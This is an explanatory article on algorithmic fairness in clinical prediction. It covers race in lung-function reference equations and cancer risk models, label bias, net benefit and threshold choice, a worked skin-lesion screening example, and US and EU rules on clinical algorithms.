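Spirometry measures how much air a patient can blow out. Taller people have larger lungs, so doctors compare the result with the volume they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For years, many also took race into account. The Global Lung Function Initiative's 2012 equations (GLI-2012) predict smaller lung volumes for healthy Black people than for healthy White people. The 2022 replacement, GLI-Global, gives four racial groups equal weight and uses the same reference for every race. The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend GLI-Global for all patients.

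Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, calculated how far the new reference moves from the old one for Black patients, as a share of the gap between the old references:

φ = (GLI-Global − Black reference) / (White reference − Black reference).

For the volume a person can exhale in one second, φ is about 0.62. Suppose the old equations predicted 4.0 liters for a White man and 3.4 liters for a Black man of the same age and height. The new reference for both men would be 3.4 + 0.62 × 0.6, or 3.77 liters. Their results, as a percentage of the predicted volume, would change as follows:

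| Measured volume | Old reference, Black patient | Old reference, White patient | New reference, either patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 liters | 85% | 73% | 77% |
| 3.1 liters | 91% | 78% | 82% |

If a clinic treats results below 80% as abnormal, the new reference changes the result of a Black man who exhales 2.9 liters from normal to abnormal, and that of a White man who exhales 3.1 liters from abnormal to normal. Asian patients are also more likely to get an abnormal result than before, because the new reference is about 39% of the way from their old one to the White one.

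An abnormal result on a lung function test can help someone get treatment, disability payments or higher priority for a lung transplant, but it can also disqualify them from firefighting or from surgery for lung cancer. In 1978, American rules for cotton workers required an adjustment for race to prevent employers from rejecting Black applicants because of their lung volumes.

The old and new equations satisfy different fairness criteria. Scores from the race-specific equations have the same distribution in every group, which satisfies independence. But several studies found that Black and White people with the same unadjusted lung volume had the same risk of death, so the same race-specific score corresponds to different risks in the two groups, which violates sufficiency. Scores from GLI-Global satisfy sufficiency but violate independence, because they are lower on average for Black patients.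 Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider sufficiency appropriate for clinical care and note that the harm in some other uses is predictable from the impossibility theorem.

The studies of death rates are weaker evidence than they seem. If Black patients die earlier partly because they get worse care, a score that rates their lungs lower can match their death rates more closely without measuring their lungs any better. Adibi and Sadatsafavi demonstrated a similar problem with a deliberately bad equation that predicted the same healthy volume for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Its AUC for predicting death within ten years was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for GLI-2012. Lung volume declines with age, so the bad equation's scores partly measured age.

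The right reference depends on why lung volumes differ. A lower reference makes damage look normal if pollution, dangerous work and poverty have harmed the lungs of Black patients, while a higher one makes healthy people look ill if the difference is harmless. GLI-Global would be correct for Black patients if harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap with White patients. An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others attributed only 26.3% of the gap to social factors. At that share, the reference in the example would be 3.56 liters, and a Black man who exhaled 2.9 liters would be at 82% of the reference, which is normal.

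In *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025) investigated what race had been a proxy for. They used data on 156,526 healthy adults from the UK Biobank research project and 3,367 from NHANES, an American health survey. Standing height explained 17% of the difference in lung volume between Black and White adults in the British data and 5% in the American data. Sitting height, which reflects the length of the upper body, explained a further 8% and 26%. After adjustment for body size, factors such as income, education, smoke and air pollution explained almost none of the remaining difference.

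These results do not show that the remaining difference is innate. Shah and colleagues measured people's current circumstances, but lungs develop in childhood and adolescence. Poor conditions in childhood can also affect growth, so sitting height may partly reflect deprivation. Both sides can accept the finding about sitting height and still disagree about whether an equation should adjust for it.

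For Black participants, the average error of an equation that included sitting height and waist circumference was 13% lower than that of GLI-Global in the British data and 24% lower in the American data. But the researchers measured error against the actual lung volumes of people who seemed healthy. If past exposures have already reduced those volumes, the most accurate equation also treats that loss as normal. Adjusting for waist circumference raises a similar problem if excess weight reduces a patient's lung function.

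Patients and doctors also disagree about whether to use race-specific or race-averaged lung equations. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. In another survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% preferred the race-averaged ones.

Medical societies have removed race from other equations too. In kidney care, an adjustment raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this adjustment delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. For example, if a transplant list required an estimate of 20 or below, the adjustment would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 21 and make them ineligible. Societies have also revised equations for cardiovascular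 risk and for vaginal birth after a cesarean. But two societies kept race in their calculators for thoracic surgery and bone fractures, because removing it would have disproportionately reduced accuracy for underserved groups.

### Family history of cancer

People with a family history of colorectal cancer have a higher risk of the disease, and doctors often screen them earlier. But doctors do not ask every patient about family history, and some patients do not know theirs. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how this missing information affects predictions for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States.

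| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Didn't know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, compared with none | 0.98 times | 1.74 times |

A reported family history predicted cancer in White participants but not in Black participants. A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let the weight of family history differ by race, the model was better calibrated for both groups. The share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

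The AUC barely changed, rising from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall. A developer who looked only at the AUC might have decided that race was not worth including. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, so within a single group it can stay the same even if the model underestimates everyone's risk.

Zink and colleagues consider underreporting of family history among Black participants an important cause of these results, but it probably can't be the only one. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have an affected relative, and their risk is 2.6%, compared with 1.5% for the rest. If half of the 1,000 don't report it, the risk is still 2.6% among those who do. Among everyone else it rises only to 1.56%, because just 500 of those 9,500 people have an unreported family history. A reported family history would still multiply the risk by about 1.7. For a reported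 history to predict nothing, many of the reports would have to be wrong too, or something else, such as screening, would have to differ between the groups.

The researchers acknowledge other kinds of misreporting. Their results held when they coded family history differently or added factors such as income and insurance. Among people with no reported family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer, which the researchers attribute partly to screening, access to care and the environment. Because they added race and its interaction with family history at the same time, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting for poor data.

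### When to remove race and when to add it

Removing race from the lung equations and adding it to the cancer model both raise the estimated risk for many Black patients. But the more important difference is in what the labels measure. The cancer model predicts an outcome researchers can observe, at least approximately, while the lung equations predict how well a patient's lungs would work if they were healthy, which nobody can observe in someone who is ill.

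In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a result that helps explain why the label matters. Suppose a model learns to predict a label Y that stands in for the true outcome Z. Adding group membership A to the other inputs X changes its predictions by a fixed amount. Leaving A out then gives better predictions of Z if, on average among people with the same X, A is either unrelated to Z or related to Z and Y in opposite directions.

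| Model | Label | True outcome of interest | At the same inputs, Black patients have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Future cost | Need for care | Lower costs, but no less need |
| Colorectal cancer | Recorded cancer | Cancer | Higher recorded risk, and probably higher true risk |
| Lung reference | Volume in people who seem healthy | Volume without harmful exposures | Lower volume, for disputed reasons |

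In the cost case, the condition favors leaving race out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data by training two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs, race, sex and age. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it selected more Black patients. The test does not isolate the effect of race, because the smaller model also left out past costs. The commercial algorithm was biased even without race as an input, so removing race is not enough when other inputs reflect the same unequal access to care.

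In the cancer case, the label and the true outcome probably differ by race in the same direction, so the condition gives no reason to leave race out. If doctors missed more cancers in Black participants, the true difference in risk would be larger than the recorded one. Adding race would still help, but the correction would be too small.

For the lungs, the condition favors removing race if harmful exposures explain the whole gap. If they explain only part of it, the condition does not show whether to remove race, but the two references can be compared using the earlier example. If exposures explain 26.3% of the gap, the correct reference for the Black man is 3.56 liters. The race-specific reference is then 0.16 liters too low, and the race-averaged one is 0.21 liters too high. The race-averaged reference is closer only if exposures explain more than 31% of the gap. Even if they explain less,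 a clinic might still prefer the race-averaged reference if missing lung disease does more harm than investigating a healthy patient.

Using race in a prediction model and leaving it out both have critics. Khor and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, describe the concern that using race judges individuals by group averages and makes a social category look like a biological one. They also describe the concern that leaving race out makes predictions less accurate and may especially harm minority patients. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race can fail when a model overfits or its label is biased, and they call for better medical data in the long run.

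Racial categories may also fit new patients poorly. When Shah and colleagues tested their British equations on Hispanic Americans, they had to classify them as "Other" because the British data had no Hispanic category. Adding race then increased the average error by 22% in the model that used standing height. Replacing race with direct measurements can avoid this problem, but the measurements don't always capture all the predictive information in race. When their model already included sitting height and waist circumference, adding race still reduced the error for Black participants by 40.3% in the British data, but by only 0.9% in the American data.

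## How should a clinical team choose metrics and methods?

A team starting to build a model rarely knows whether its problem resembles the cost algorithm, which needed a new label, or the colorectal cancer model, which needed information about race. To find out, Jones and colleagues suggest that the team first identify how the groups differ, then decide whether a model should use the difference, and only then choose a metric and a remedy.

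### The three-step framework

The team first asks whether the data have a presentation, prevalence or annotation disparity, or more than one. The team then judges each disparity by the questions described earlier, such as whether it will persist where hospitals use the model and whether a known biological mechanism explains it.

The third step depends on that judgment. If the pathway is fair, ordinary training is probably suitable for all three disparities, and the team can use bias-preserving metrics such as equal opportunity. If the scan doesn't clearly show the patient's group, it may help to give the model that information, much as doctors consider a patient's age along with the scan.

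If the pathway is unfair, the advice differs by disparity:

- For a prevalence disparity, collect more data, correct the imbalance by resampling, or remove group information from the features. Make the model as accurate as possible in each group and monitor a metric such as demographic parity.
- For an annotation disparity, relabel the data by one consistent standard. Any other fix needs strong assumptions about the errors, and without true labels the team may not be able to detect the problem at all.
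- For a presentation disparity, collect or generate unbiased data, because it is unclear whether any current method works. Make the model as accurate as possible in each group, but do not expect the groups' metrics to be comparable.

The advice on prevalence disparities needs some caution. Removing group information did little against these disparities in later experiments, and enforcing demographic parity could make a model flag healthy people.

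### A worked case: skin lesions

Suppose a health service wants a classifier to recommend biopsies in a new screening program for people with a changing mole. The training photographs come from one dermatology clinic, with 1,000 patients in each of two groups. Patients in group 1 have darker skin and tend to live farther from the clinic. The clinic recorded cancer in 200 patients in group 0 and 100 in group 1. To match the running example's numbers, suppose an irregular border appears in 80% of the recorded cancers and 10% of the other moles in both groups. The classifier flags every mole with an irregular border.

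The team should start by asking the clinic:

- How did patients get an appointment? If people in group 1 came only after a referral, some of those with cancer may never have arrived.
- Who had a biopsy, and who labeled the other moles?
- How advanced were the cancers when the clinic photographed them, and did it use the same camera for everyone?
- Which of these practices will continue in the screening program?

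Suppose the clinic says it biopsied 700 patients in group 0 but only 400 in group 1, and dermatologists labeled the rest benign by eye. A biopsy confirmed every recorded cancer, so the doubtful labels are those of the 300 unbiopsied patients in group 0 and the 600 in group 1.

The team should recheck a random sample of these moles, say 150 from each group, using experts who do not know the patient's group. Rechecking only the most suspicious moles would find errors faster but would not show how common they are. The experts also need a standard that does not depend on the original doctors, such as a new examination a year later, with a biopsy if any doubt remains.

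*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows the value of giving everyone the same test. It uses an American health survey that gave all participants a blood test for diabetes and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was one of its inputs.

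If doctors had missed 100 cancers among the 600 unbiopsied moles in group 1, a sample of 150 of those moles would contain about 25 of them. Suppose the experts find none in either group. With 95% confidence, the error rate is then below about 2% (3 divided by 150), so doctors missed at most about 12 cancers in group 1, too few for wrong labels to explain a gap of 100.

Either the cancer is rarer in group 1, or some people with cancer never reached the clinic. The clinic's records cannot show which is true, but a regional cancer registry or the first months of screening might. The next table shows what each finding would mean for the team.

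| Finding | Remedy | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer is rarer in group 1 | Ordinary training, with group information if it helps | Calibration and error rates in each group |
| People with cancer never reached the clinic | Recruit them; until then, give the recorded cancers more weight | Error rates on the records; calibration and share flagged in the reweighted data |
| Doctors missed cancers | Relabel | Error rates and calibration against the new labels only |
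| Cancers look different, or the clinic saw them later | Photograph earlier cancers; try another imaging method | Each group's results separately, next to dermatologists' results on the same photographs |

Even in the first case, a gap in error rates may reflect only a different mix of easy and hard moles, so the team should also compare similar patients across groups.

### Net benefit

Whether an error in a predicted risk matters depends on what doctors do with the prediction. Suppose they biopsy a mole when the risk of cancer is at least 10%. At that threshold they accept nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a false alarm costs a ninth as much as a found cancer is worth. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to combine both kinds of result:

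NB = TP/N − t/(1 − t) × FP/N,

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of patients and t is the threshold.

| Per 1,000 patients, t = 10% | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Net benefit of the classifier | 0.151 | 0.070 |
| Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone | 0.111 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.070 is equivalent to finding 70 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary biopsies. In both groups, the classifier has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone. Its lower net benefit in group 1 does not show that it is unfair, because only 100 of the 1,000 people in that group have cancer, so the net benefit there cannot exceed 0.100.

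Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt the formula so that groups can be compared:

sNB = 1 − π + λ × NB.

Here π is the group's prevalence, and λ is the share of the disease's harm that treatment prevents. A group with no disease scores 1, and a group in which everyone is ill and untreated scores 0. If treatment prevents half of the harm, the classifier raises group 0's score from 0.80 to 0.876 and group 1's from 0.90 to 0.935, which narrows the gap from 0.10 to about 0.06. The formula depends on prevalence, so if people with cancer are missing from the records, group 1 is worse off than its score suggests.

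Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied this measure to a model that refers people at risk of diabetes to a lifestyle program, using records of 477,558 people in Britain. Without any program, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised both scores and narrowed the gap by 48. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, but it made both groups worse off.

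Teams usually calculate net benefit after training. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smooth version of it that teams can maximize during training.

### When one threshold serves every group

Let B be the benefit of treating an ill patient and C the harm of treating a healthy one. Treating a patient with risk p is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, so the best threshold is

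t = C/(B + C).

With B = 9 and C = 1, the formula gives the 10% threshold for biopsies. It does not include the patient's group, so if a model is calibrated in every group and the benefits and harms are the same for everyone, one threshold is best for all groups. This agrees with Long's view of decision thresholds.

*Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on insurance records of 5.8 million Americans. The models predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Training methods that penalized differences between groups or focused on the worst-off group typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a suitable threshold.

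If a model is miscalibrated in one group, the team can correct the scores or move the cutoff for that group. For example, if the usual cutoff is 10% but a score of 6% in that group corresponds to an actual risk of 10%, the team can lower the group's cutoff to 6% so that its members are treated the same as others with the same risk.

Equalizing error rates can do harm in this setting. In the diabetes survey, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assumed that a screening test is worthwhile for people whose risk of diabetes is 1.5% or more. If that threshold applied to everyone, screening would miss 1.7% of White people with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White people and 2.5% for Asian people would make both rates 0.7%. But some White people would then have tests that do them more harm than good, and some Asian people would go without tests that would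 help them.

These results assume correct labels. They also assume that treatment helps every group equally and that there is enough of it for everyone.

If, as in the statin study, statins are worthwhile above a risk of 7.5% and lower a patient's risk by 27.5%, the harm of taking them is equivalent to about 2 percentage points of risk (27.5% of 7.5%). If the drug worked half as well in some group, patients in that group would need a risk of 15% for the benefit to equal the harm. That would justify a higher threshold for the group, provided the evidence for the weaker effect came from trials and not from the biased records.

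When tests are scarce, testing one patient means not testing another. Testing the people at highest risk usually does the most good overall, but a health service may want to prioritize people who are already worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice for lung cancer screening when only 3% of people could have a scan. Among the policies that made the best use of the scans, the overall benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth of the population varied by 4.2. Favoring deprived areas would therefore reduce the overall benefit only slightly in this case.

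Such trade-offs have no technically correct answer. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to divide a limited budget for rides to court between Black and White defendants. Only 19% chose the division that would keep the most people out of jail.

### When the cause stays uncertain

If the team cannot identify the cause of the bias, it can check how much its conclusions depend on that cause. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) provide software for this in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The user draws a causal diagram of how the records differ from the target population and sets a limit on the size of the problem, such as the share of labels that are wrong or patients who are missing. The program then finds the lowest and highest values a fairness metric could have in any causal model that fits the records and those assumptions.

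In the skin case, a simple calculation gives these ranges for group 1:

| Assumption | True positive rate | Positive predictive value | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels are correct | 80% | 47% | 17% |
| Doctors missed up to 12 cancers of any kind | 71–82% | 47–54% | 17% |
| Doctors missed up to 12 cancers at random | 80% | 47–53% | 17% |

The true positive rate in the last row is exact only under the doubtful assumption that doctors missed cancers at random. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding more to see which ones the result depends on.

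Fawkes and colleagues tested common metrics on 14 standard fairness datasets, all of which had at least one of the problems they studied. Demographic parity, which does not use the labels, was the least sensitive to these problems, and predictive parity was the most sensitive. In one income dataset, the equalized odds gap could reach its largest possible value with only 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing. These results describe worst cases, and a metric that is less sensitive to these problems is not necessarily the right one for a clinical team to use.

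The team should also compare the decisions that follow from each explanation. If cancer is rarer in group 1, the risk is 47% for a mole with an irregular border and 2.4% for one without. If 125 people with cancer never reached the clinic, the risks in the whole group are 67% and 5.3%. With a threshold of 10%, doctors would biopsy the same moles either way, so the program can begin before anyone knows which explanation is correct.

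Suppose the program also offers a follow-up appointment at a risk of 4% or more. Each unnecessary appointment then does 1/24 as much harm as finding a cancer does good. If cancer is rarer, following up everyone in group 1 without an irregular border would find 20 cancers and lead to 810 unnecessary appointments, a net loss equivalent to about 14 found cancers. If people are missing from the records, it would find 45 cancers with the same number of unnecessary appointments, a net gain of about 11. Follow-up is therefore worthwhile only if the team thinks missing records are at least 55% likely to be the explanation, and here it would be worth paying for a survey.

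### Why fairness may not carry over to another hospital

A model that passes every check at one site can fail at the next. One example is the skin model that Schrouff and colleagues took from the United States to Colombia. In another, they used data from 17,641 patients in general units of a Boston hospital to train a model to predict which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The test data included 10,442 patients in the hospital's cardiac units.

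Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 percentage points in both places, but the pattern was different. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units:

| | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap before the adjustment | similar to cardiac units | 0.05 |
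| Equalized odds gap after the adjustment | 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap after the adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The adjustment almost eliminated unfairness where the researchers applied it, but roughly tripled unfairness elsewhere. Equalized odds is sure to carry over from one site to another if, within each age group, patients with long stays have similar records at both sites and so do patients with short stays. Here, patients entered the two kinds of unit for different reasons, which affected their other illnesses and their treatment, and the model had no information about those reasons.

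Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. A hospital can also run the model for a while without showing its predictions to doctors, and keep checking it afterward. In the skin case, the team should test the classifier on photographs from the screening program itself, because the clinic's cameras and patients may differ from the program's.

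### Are causal diagrams guesswork?

A skeptic could object that the framework replaces a simple measurement with a speculative account of the data. Schrouff and colleagues partly support this objection, since they call their diagrams purely illustrative and warn against using them for medical purposes without validation.

Jones and colleagues reply that every method makes causal assumptions, whether or not anyone states them. A team that reweights the skin data assumes that patients are missing, and a team that leaves the data alone assumes that the records are right. A guessed diagram may still be wrong, but stating its assumptions allows a team to test them. For example, rechecking 150 moles ruled out missed cancers as the main explanation.

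Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also object that it may be impossible to say precisely what changing a person's race would mean. This is a problem for counterfactual fairness, but much less so for the first step of the framework. A team can check whether a clinic biopsied fewer people in one group without imagining any of them as a member of another.

### Does accountability require a standard metric?

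If each team chooses its own metric, it can choose the one that makes its model look best. A single required metric would prevent this and make models easier to compare, but a harmful change could still improve the score. In the diabetes example, random referrals narrowed the gap by harming everyone.

Teams can be held accountable without a universal fairness metric if they commit to their choices in advance. Before testing the model, the team would publish its causal assumptions, metric and threshold, along with the evidence that would lead it to revise them. Afterward, it would publish the confusion matrix and calibration for every group so that critics could calculate the metrics they prefer. Reporting standards already partly support this approach. According to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 11 of the 27 items in TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, prompt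 developers to consider underserved groups.

### What US and EU rules require

Neither the main US anti-discrimination rule for clinical algorithms nor the EU's AI Act prescribes a fairness metric. Both allow some use of group data.

The US rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and applies to health programs that receive federal money. It prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through patient care decision support tools (CustomsMobile, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from these tools. The rule therefore does not ban race as an input. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that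 the rule also covers tools that are not automated, such as triage flowcharts.

The duty to identify tools fits medical imaging poorly because a model that reads only chest X-rays has no input labeled "race", even though it can infer race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model.

Providers had to comply by May 2025, but enforcement is uncertain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that the health department had made its intentions less clear by removing online guidance and reorganizing. In October 2025 a federal court struck down other parts of the rule, which had expanded the definition of sex discrimination. The department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those parts, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*.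 The section on decision support tools was still in the federal regulations in February 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2027 and 2028. The later date, August 2, 2028, applies to AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

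The amendments also added Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Sensitive data include ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. The law firm DLA Piper explains that developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data this way only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective. A European team that wanted to compare the skin classifier's results by ethnic origin would therefore first have to show that anonymized records would not be effective. The digital rights group EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data.
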